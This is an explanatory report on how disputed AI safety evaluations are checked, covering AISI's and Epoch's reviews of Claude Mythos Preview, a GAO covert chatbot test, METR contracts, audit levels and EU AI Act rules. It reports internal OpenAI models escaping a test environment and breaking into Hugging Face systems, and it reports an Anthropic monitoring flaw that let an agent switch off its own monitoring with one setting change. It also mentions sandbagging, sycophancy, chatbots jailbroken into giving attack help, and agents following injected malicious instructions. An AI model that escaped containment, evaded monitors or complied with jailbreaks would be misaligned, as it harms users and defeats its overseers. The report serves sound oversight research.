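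A faulty hosting service can weaken a model, so one recommendation is that evaluators use the exploratory items to check that their results roughly match the developer's scores or other published ones, and investigate large differences. Five items are too few for this check, because a model that answers 80% of questions correctly will get all five right about a third of the time.

The check may also bias results towards the developer's figure. An evaluator that looks hard for bugs only when its score differs from the developer's will tend to remove errors that cause disagreement and miss those that produce agreement. It can reduce this bias by reading a fixed sample of transcripts whatever the score.

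### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the central claim was that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, to let them secure their software.

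Most sceptics could not test the model. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes one who thought it "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate it. This critic accepted some of the results, but wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped.

AISI could answer part of this, because it had access to the model and had been testing earlier models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

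AISI also tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full takeover requires 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the average progress is more informative. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to complete a second network, which simulates industrial equipment, but AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems because it got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems.

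The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI had confirmed a large improvement and left open how much damage the model could do in practice, though the journalist Tom Quinn took its conclusion to mean that Anthropic's claim was still unsettled.

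The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Alexander Babuta, who directs its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, gave an expert opinion on the evidence but no new measurements. He told a conference that the model showed major improvements in cybersecurity and in automatically finding flaws. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* reports that he was nonetheless optimistic about the outlook.

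People also disagreed about how big an improvement must be to count as a leap. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both outpaced that faster trend. AISI could not say whether the two models' results reflected a new trend or a single jump.

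Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) brought together the public evidence. The research group distinguished finding flaws in software from exploiting a known flaw, two skills that Anthropic had mentioned side by side.

Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index to measure exploitation. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months). Epoch called Mythos Preview a clear advance in exploitation.

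Epoch also found two reasons why well-informed people had disagreed about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger. Several older benchmarks had also become too easy to show a difference between the two models. Epoch attributes AISI's May results, in which Mythos Preview completed both simulated networks, to the April version. If that is right, the figures AISI published in April describe a weaker model than the one the partners had.

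The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spent on running them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Epoch thought its advantage here probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

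Epoch's review was not fully independent of the others. Its index included a benchmark from Anthropic and AISI's scores, some of which Epoch had to read off published charts. Epoch had to leave out the model's success on the industrial network because AISI had not published the average number of steps completed there.

AISI and Epoch settled the narrower questions. AISI's tests showed that the model could take over a weakly defended network without human help, and Epoch's review cleared up the confusion over versions and supported the claim about exploitation. Nobody established how the model would perform against well-defended systems, or how much better it was at finding flaws on the same budget. Anthropic had no duty to amend its announcement in response to these findings.

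### American tests of Chinese models

Britain had no obvious stake in the result when AISI tested a foreign company's model. CAISI's tests of Chinese models are a harder case. The Chinese developer DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI did not need its cooperation to test them. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The American models were ahead on most capability tests, especially in software engineering and hacking.

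When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but less capable than the leading American models.

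Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap between 94% and 8%. The choice of attack could explain some of it, since a technique that works well on one company's models may work badly on another's. A model running on its developer's servers may also have filters around it that a downloaded copy lacks.

Critics have good reason to ask whether CAISI is neutral. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the DeepSeek results as proof of American dominance and a warning against relying on foreign AI. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, a test on which American models were always likely to look better. In a notice about the international network, NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

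The same sentence in NIST's notice commits CAISI to "gold-standard measurement science", and a body can promote its country's interests and still measure accurately. DeepSeek's public weights provide a stronger defence, because a sceptical institute in another country could run its own comparison. If it used different attacks and still found a large gap, CAISI's nationality would hardly matter. The international network would be a good place for such a comparison, but the United States, which helped lead the 2024 pilot, is not among the participants listed for the two later exercises.

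### A covert test by a congressional watchdog

Official testers can also work without a developer's cooperation by posing as ordinary customers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok this way in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that the investigators' prompts triggered every chatbot's safeguards. The investigators then got around the safeguards with common techniques, and each chatbot provided information that could help someone plan an attack.

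GAO did not say which result belonged to which company, so readers can't use the report to rank the chatbots. One covert test per chatbot can show that its safeguards can be broken, but not how often they fail. The companies have also updated their products since the spring.

OpenAI disputed GAO's findings. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), the company told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three (0.9%) that fell short of its current policies. GAO had instead tested whether a whole conversation yielded workable information, and found that it did for ChatGPT.

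Both statements can be true. GAO's measure is better for judging a safeguard meant to prevent an attack, because a person can assemble a plan from answers that each look acceptable. OpenAI's count is more useful for finding which responses to fix. GAO can report its findings to Congress, but it can't order a company to accept them.

### How well institutes would serve as referees

Access is the best argument for giving institutes this role. In April 2026 AISI could test a model that most of its critics could only read about. Institutes can also employ people with security clearance, who can examine material too dangerous to publish and compare it with what their governments know about real threats. A government institute might be able to see the weapons evidence that the Oxford proposal would keep from its own panel.

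Institutes don't earn money from a favourable result, whereas a contracted evaluator may want the developer's business again. Because AISI gives successive models the same tests, it can judge whether a new model is a real advance.

The main weakness is that a developer can withdraw its cooperation. An institute that publishes an embarrassing finding may get less time with the next model, or none, and its staff know this. Relying on a developer's goodwill for access is a bigger problem for a referee than for a tester, because a referee sometimes has to rule against that developer.

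Ministers can also influence institutes by setting their budgets and priorities, and many ministers want AI companies to invest in their country. The network's shift from "safety" to "measurement" shows that governments can change what their institutes are for, though it does not show that any minister altered a result.

Institutes also have too few people to check every disputed figure. Seah and colleagues list 70 contributors to the exercise on agents, which tested only four main models in its two sets of tests. They ran the fraud and leakage tasks once for each combination of model and language. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision the work will inform and which results would change it. On that basis, an institute would be right to ignore a dispute over a two-point difference on a benchmark and spend its time on one that could affect whether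 a model is judged safe to release.

An institute's own result may also be in dispute. AISI could hardly have ruled impartially on whether its simulated networks were too easy. Another member of the institutes' network could referee instead, and the 2024 pilot suggests that institutes are willing to share their logs with one another. If the model was closed, though, the second institute would need the developer's permission to test it.

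## Outside evaluators and auditors

Like government institutes, private evaluators need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Some also accept money from the developer. A contract usually sets the terms. Anyone citing an outside evaluator's result in a dispute should check what the contract allowed the evaluator to see and publish.

### A contracted evaluation step by step

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a well-documented example. Under a standard non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its Codex harness and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire.

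Agreements also limit the time for testing, often to a few days. Charnock and colleagues point out that with more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in their setup and run the tests again. But a long evaluation takes up the developer's staff time and can delay a release. Short deadlines make disputes harder to settle, because an evaluator who gets a surprising score on the last day has no time to check whether the harness caused it.

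METR then ran its software tasks and sent its draft to OpenAI for approval. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the draft for confidential information and leave the conclusions about risk alone, and METR says OpenAI did so.

Legally, OpenAI could have gone further than the informal understanding and stopped METR from sharing any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR was free to publish only the parts based on information that had since become public.

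OpenAI's right to block conclusions could have affected the most important part of METR's report, the judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold. That judgement rested partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were still confidential, OpenAI could have blocked the judgement while letting METR publish its time-horizon estimates, which METR itself considered unreliable. METR defends confidential sharing and thinks it reasonable for developers to check reports for leaks, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight because OpenAI could block its conclusions.

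Other agreements have given the developer less control. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't check this, but they know that METR saw the redacted material.

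### Independence and the AEF-1 standard

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. It adds two practical conditions, that the evaluator can run and repeat the tests and can keep working over time.

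The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, has tried to turn such principles into contract terms. According to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the network launched in San Diego with a new standard for independent evaluations. The standard is AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates the current version to 4 December 2025. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, groups its terms under five headings:

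- **Access and resources.** Evaluators need at least open-ended queries, and ideally access to the model's internals. They also need enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Payment must not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose conflicts, including financial dependence on the developer.
- **Analytic autonomy.** The evaluator chooses the methods, including what counts as success, and controls the interpretation and the write-up.
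- **Transparent methods and results.** Reports must contain enough detail for readers to interpret the scores.
- **Sensitive information.** Evaluators may withhold hazardous details and protected intellectual property. As SecureBio applies the standard, developers cannot remove unfavourable findings, and the evaluator states whether any redaction materially affects the conclusions.

OpenAI's right to block some of METR's conclusions appears to conflict with SecureBio's version of the last term, even though METR staff helped write AEF-1. The standard is voluntary, so an evaluator can rely on it only if the developer has accepted it in a contract.

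SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 in several ways. It publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't present SecureBio's findings out of context. It also keeps some tasks private and compares scores on them with scores on the rest, which helps to detect leaks. It reports only summary statistics, to stop developers from training towards particular tasks. However, this makes disputes harder to investigate, because the developer can't compare its results with SecureBio's item by item.

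Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator with enough access to be worth assessing. They studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. For instance, evaluators who rely on free credits may avoid findings that could lead the provider to withdraw the credits. A contract that separates payment from results doesn't remove this pressure because, as Brundage and colleagues note, an auditor may still expect future work to depend on pleasing the client.

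### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels that evaluators and developers could use as a shared vocabulary. Each level combines black-box, grey-box or white-box access with a certain amount of information about the model, and each suits a different kind of disagreement.

AL1 means black-box access, in which an evaluator can only query the model and see its outputs, and receives minimal information. Charnock and colleagues think this may be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk. An evaluator with AL1 access could try new attacks and show that a claim about safeguards is false. In the invented chatbot dispute, it could run both sets of requests against the same version. But if its figure differed from the developer's, it might not know enough about the developer's test to explain why.

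AL2 means grey-box access with substantial information, which could include the developer's own results and methods. It might suit a model that is much more capable than its predecessor. The evaluator could use the model's next-word probabilities (log-probabilities) to get less noisy scores. It could also compare its harnesses, budgets and graders with the developer's. AL2 would therefore help most with disagreements over how the two sides ran their tests.

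AL3 means white-box access with comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues suggest it when a model's capabilities increase sharply, or when a release decision depends on the evaluation. It gives evaluators the best chance of telling whether a low score reflects inability or deliberate underperformance, because they can examine the model's internals and retrain it. No current method can guarantee an answer, even with this access.

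Developers worry, with some reason, that deeper access will leak trade secrets. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the risk by letting evaluators use these tools through a controlled interface, without handing over the model's parameters.

### Four levels of assurance

Access levels describe what an evaluator can see, but Brundage and colleagues are more concerned with how far other people can trust the evaluator's conclusion. They want auditors to check developers' claims and examine the whole company, including its security, computing hardware and decision-making. Each report would state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are their rough estimates.

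| Level | Length and cost | Basis for the conclusion | Disagreement it could resolve | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several model versions; company statements taken largely on trust | Whether standard tests reveal a dangerous capability or an obvious safeguard failure | Gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to internals, sample logs, staff interviews, reruns of some company tests | Whether the company reported only favourable results, or tested a different model from the one it released | Hidden training runs and problems outside the sample |
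| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access and continuous monitoring | Whether the company hid a major training run or misrepresented important facts | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several teams | Whether the company is deliberately cheating, even if the other side assumes the worst | Unknown methods of evasion |

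Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for the most advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable and thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year. They were much less certain about the higher levels, but thought these might be feasible in 2027 if investment began soon.

An AAL-2 auditor could examine the chatbot's 4% result by rerunning a sample of the 1,000 attempts, checking that the tested model matched the public one, and looking for earlier runs with worse results. The auditor would still need a standard for deciding whether 4% is adequate, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no accepted audit criteria detailed enough for this.

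An accurate audit of one system can also mislead readers about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, a developer may have a well-protected public chatbot and a riskier internal model with broader permissions, or it may relax a filter after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the conditions its conclusion depends on, and any certificate to lapse when those conditions change.

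Under their plan, the company could correct factual errors and respond to draft conclusions, and the auditor would record the company's objections. Disagreements the two couldn't settle would go to arbitration. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against the claim, which is known as an adverse inference.

This is the closest of the private proposals to adjudication, but it is designed for disputes between the auditor and the company. The outside experts who got 22% would have no right to start the process or have their evidence heard.

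### Evaluators inside the company

Some claims are almost impossible to test through an API because they concern the developer's own systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts to examine such systems from the inside.

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. An agent could change a single setting to make the software misclassify its activity, which greatly reduced the chance that anyone would monitor it. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outside evaluator with only API access would have had little chance of finding it.

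In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated an incident in which internal OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had planned for two days on site but allowed six so that the investigators could follow up on gaps in the evidence. They asked for and received a more complete set of transcripts, but they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

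Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body, and in the longer term to a government.

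They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. The clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but they would see the results before deciding whether to allow publication, so published assessments would tend to be the favourable ones. An adjudicator should give much less weight to a good report if the developer could have suppressed a bad one.

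### Two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings in August. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models for these tests. Brundage and colleagues count the exercise among the promising early developments in outside assessment.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and concluded that the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because they were more willing to help simulated users do harm. Except for o3, every model tested from either company showed some sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users too readily.

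OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they were good at following the developer's instructions over conflicting ones from users, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but gave more false answers.

The companies could agree on all of those rates and still disagree about which model is safer. A doctor may prefer a model that admits it doesn't know, while someone who wants a research assistant may find a model useless if it declines most questions.

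Rivals make good testers in some respects, because they have the necessary skill and a commercial reason to look for faults. Anthropic even published a comparison that partly favoured its competitor. But each company knew that the other was about to publish too, which may have encouraged restraint. Each also used its own tests, so the exercise did little to directly check any particular number in a system card. Neither company could require the other to change a claim.

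### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has also let an outsider, METR, publicly criticise its risk reports, which explain why the company considers the danger from its models low. METR often reads non-public material alongside the reports before publishing its own assessment.

The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge what the public version left out. Brundage and colleagues consider this review one of the first AAL-1 audits.

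METR was more critical of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. METR said the March version generally presented the evidence clearly but had weak reasoning or analysis in several places. Its main disagreement was over how reliably Anthropic's alignment tests would detect a model with harmful aims.

METR's clearest disagreement came in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

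METR was criticising the argument, not claiming that the risk was high. An outsider needs strong evidence of danger to show that a model is dangerous, but only needs to find a serious gap in the developer's evidence to show that the developer hasn't proved its case. Whether such a gap is enough to stop a release depends on who has the burden of proof, and no rule in these reviews assigns it.

The May review has an original and an updated version because METR expected Anthropic to revise its report. METR recommends the original, which assesses the report as METR first received it. Without the original, a developer could quietly fix an argument and make its critic look mistaken.

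These reviews have made expert disagreement visible, which system cards rarely do. METR does not always dissent. It later agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the company's mid-July models, though it disputed whether they had crossed a warning threshold. But Anthropic does not have to accept METR's criticisms. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, may request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

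### Researchers without a contract

Outside replicators are free to publish whatever they find, because they have signed no agreement with the developer about their research. But they must accept the same terms of service as every other customer. These terms commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which is what testing those safeguards involves. A company that notices hundreds of dangerous requests from one account may suspend it, whatever the researcher's motives. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

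An account suspension can ruin a replication even if nobody goes to court. Suppose a researcher plans 500 attempts and the developer suspends the account after 60. With so few attempts, chance could explain quite a large gap between the researcher's result and the developer's.

Outside researchers also can't rerun a test if the developer has retired the model version described in its system card, and a different result from the next version proves little. OpenAI never publicly released the version of o3 that produced its first FrontierMath score. Charnock and colleagues therefore consider it important for independent replication that developers keep each version available after replacing it. Open-weight models avoid the problem, because researchers can keep their own copies.

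In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbour to protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and a technical one to protect them from account suspension. For ordinary software, the US cybersecurity agency CISA already recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and promise not to sue over it.

A safe harbour could also shelter people who only pretend to do research. A developer can't easily tell someone replicating an evaluation from a criminal by reading their prompts. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors and researchers who follow established good practice, and they want victims to still have someone to hold liable. These conditions are reasonable, but they would favour researchers at well-known institutions if the developer decided who qualified.

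Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest putting a safe harbour into the evaluation agreement. This would help an evaluator who worries that a harsh report could lead to a lawsuit. Someone without an agreement would still need protection in the terms of service or in law.

### Who should do the measuring

The AI industry mostly treats outside testing as a supplement to its own. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can confirm safety claims, make methods more robust and supply missing expertise, but it recommends them only "where appropriate". Developers have good practical reasons for this, since they know their models best, can test them throughout training, and often can't wait for an outsider before making a decision.

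Critics object to letting the developer decide when an outside check is appropriate. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, argued in a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that companies now write their own tests and grade themselves, and she called for independent oversight. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI who founded the auditing institute AVERI, made a similar case to Fortune (2026). He compared AI with vacuum cleaners, whose batteries independent laboratories test for fire risk.

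The two positions are closer than they look on who should run tests, since Brundage and colleagues want audits to complement internal work. They differ more on who decides whether an outside test is needed and who controls its scope and publication. Adan and colleagues hold that evaluators need control over priorities, methods, publication and continuity. Developers give up much less control in their published safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage dangerous capabilities.

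Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote passages on external evaluation from three companies' safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy refers to evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes external evaluations "as appropriate". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promises work with third parties "when available and feasible". None of the quoted passages commits the company to having an outsider replicate a particular result.

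*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks on this point and gives 25% to one that uses OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds. That framework promises outside tests of safeguards if the company decides a release warrants them and if good testers are available, but it does not explicitly commit to replication. A developer could meet those terms without ever letting anyone check a disputed result.

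### Who would pay

Illinois will require large developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2028. The simplest way to fund these audits is for the company under review to pay, but that arrangement has a poor record. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts proved false despite regular audits, as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Financial auditors often consider their independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of their firm's annual fees. AI evaluators would struggle to stay below that threshold because so few companies build the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues would let companies pay for their own audits at the lower assurance levels but require someone else to pay from AAL-3 upwards.

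Evaluators already fund their work in different ways. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money for other assessments, and discloses which applies. AVERI relies on donations. The Decoder reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, towards a target of $13 million for a staff of 14. The donors included the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI developers. Donations give an evaluator more freedom than fees from the company under test, but donors can lose interest. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, one AAL-2 audit at each of four companies would cost at least $4 million.

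Tech Policy Press published a plan for a common AI Assessment Fund that the leading companies would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. An evaluator would then no longer depend on the company whose model it was testing, but it could still depend on the industry as a whole if the contributors chose who received grants. They might refuse the next application from an evaluator whose findings had embarrassed several of them, so the fund would need trustees whom the companies could not remove.

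## European Union law: official tests and the developer's right to reply

In most countries a developer can refuse access to an evaluator, an auditor or a government institute, but the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine a developer that refuses it access. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, working through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose misuse or failure could harm people across the EU.

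*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out how the European Commission may test a model and how the developer can respond to its findings. This is the closest thing to a formal hearing on a disputed safety evaluation, but the Commission has to decide whether the developer obeyed the law, and it can often do that without deciding whose result is right.

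### The standard for evaluations

The Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk but gives few details. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, provides them. Signing the code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance with the Act in other ways. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

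Signatories must run their evaluations "with high scientific and technical rigour", which the code divides into three standards.

| Standard | Meaning | Examples of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is true of the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method | A large enough sample; repeated runs under varied conditions; steps to keep test items out of training data |
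| External validity | The result is a good guide to what the model does outside the test | A record of how the test environment differs from real use |
| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | A successful rerun by an independent party; secure release of data and code to the AI Office |

The 4% attack success rate in the invented chatbot dispute is strong on reproducibility, because a university lab reran the test and got almost the same result, but weaker on external validity. The outside experts' 22% success rate suggests that an automated attack program is a poor guide to what skilled people can do. The code also tells developers to match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the risk scenario being assessed. A developer whose scenario includes expert attackers would struggle to justify testing with the program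 alone.

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report. It must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and describe how the developer ran and scored the evaluations and elicited the model's capabilities. A developer that ran a relevant test five times could not properly report only the best run. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can easily miss rare results. In the chatbot test, 8 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, so five random transcripts would include no successes about 96% of the time.

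### Outside evaluators and the two exemptions

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own teams. These evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and proper information security. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission. This commitment is firmer than the "as appropriate" wording in some companies' own safety policies, but it has two exemptions.

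The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code was published or have gone through the full risk assessment. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, except by a negligible margin or for minor gains that add no material risk.

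The developer normally runs those benchmarks itself. Weak elicitation could therefore make the new model look no more capable than the old one, which would also remove the outside evaluator who might have noticed the problem. The code partly guards against this by requiring a safety margin for measurement error and a written justification in the Model Report, which the AI Office can question.

The second exemption applies when a developer looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't appoint any. The developer may then go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

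The code also requires signatories, after releasing a model, to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable public version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Signatories may not sue these evaluators, or cut off their access, for testing the model or publishing findings if the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. A developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

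The code removes much of the risk that these researchers will have their accounts suspended or be sued. But the developer writes the selection criteria, and a replicator it rejects is still subject to the ordinary terms of service.

### Who can start an official test

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, or to check whether the developer is complying with the Act if the documents and information already requested are insufficient. In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before demanding access, the AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal tests and safeguards.

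Only the Commission can order a test, but two groups have a formal way to prompt it:

- The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can issue a "qualified alert" about a model that it suspects of posing a concrete risk at EU level.
- A downstream provider, meaning a company that builds its own AI product on a model, can lodge a complaint that the model's developer has broken the Act.

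Neither can force the Commission to act. If the Commission opens proceedings because of a downstream provider's complaint and later wants to close them without a penalty, it must first let the provider express its views.

An academic with a conflicting result has no equivalent right. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for downstream providers. An academic can submit a replication or try to interest members of the scientific panel in it, but the regulation does not oblige the Commission to open a case in response or to hear the academic before closing one.

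### The decision demanding access

To test a model, the Commission adopts a decision that sets out what access the developer must provide, by what technical means and by when. The decision can include minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of attempts. The developer must also ensure that no other technical limits materially impede the test.

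The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The regulation lists the model's weights (its learned parameters), its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access may include everything the developer's own employees can reach, and few contracted evaluators have had that much.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the test. Without those logs, the developer can't train its next model or its filters on the test questions. But if it later disputes the result, it will have no record of its own to show which prompts the testers used or whether their harness failed, and will have to rely on what the Commission kept and is willing to disclose.

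### Choosing the experts

The Commission can run the test itself or appoint independent experts. It can select them through an open call, from a standing list or through ordinary public procurement, or it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Panel members could therefore raise the alert about a model and then test it. The regulation's list of factors that bear on an expert's independence does not include having supported an alert.

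The factors it lists are shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources, any earlier appointment to carry out evaluations for the Commission, and contracts. The Commission must look at contracts with any developer, including the one under investigation, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. Each expert must also declare any interests and keep what they learn confidential.

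A recent contract with a developer is a factor in the check but does not automatically disqualify an expert. An automatic bar would exclude much of the field, because many people who know how to test frontier models have recently done so under an agreement with a developer. The check presumably covers all developers because work for a rival could also bias an expert.

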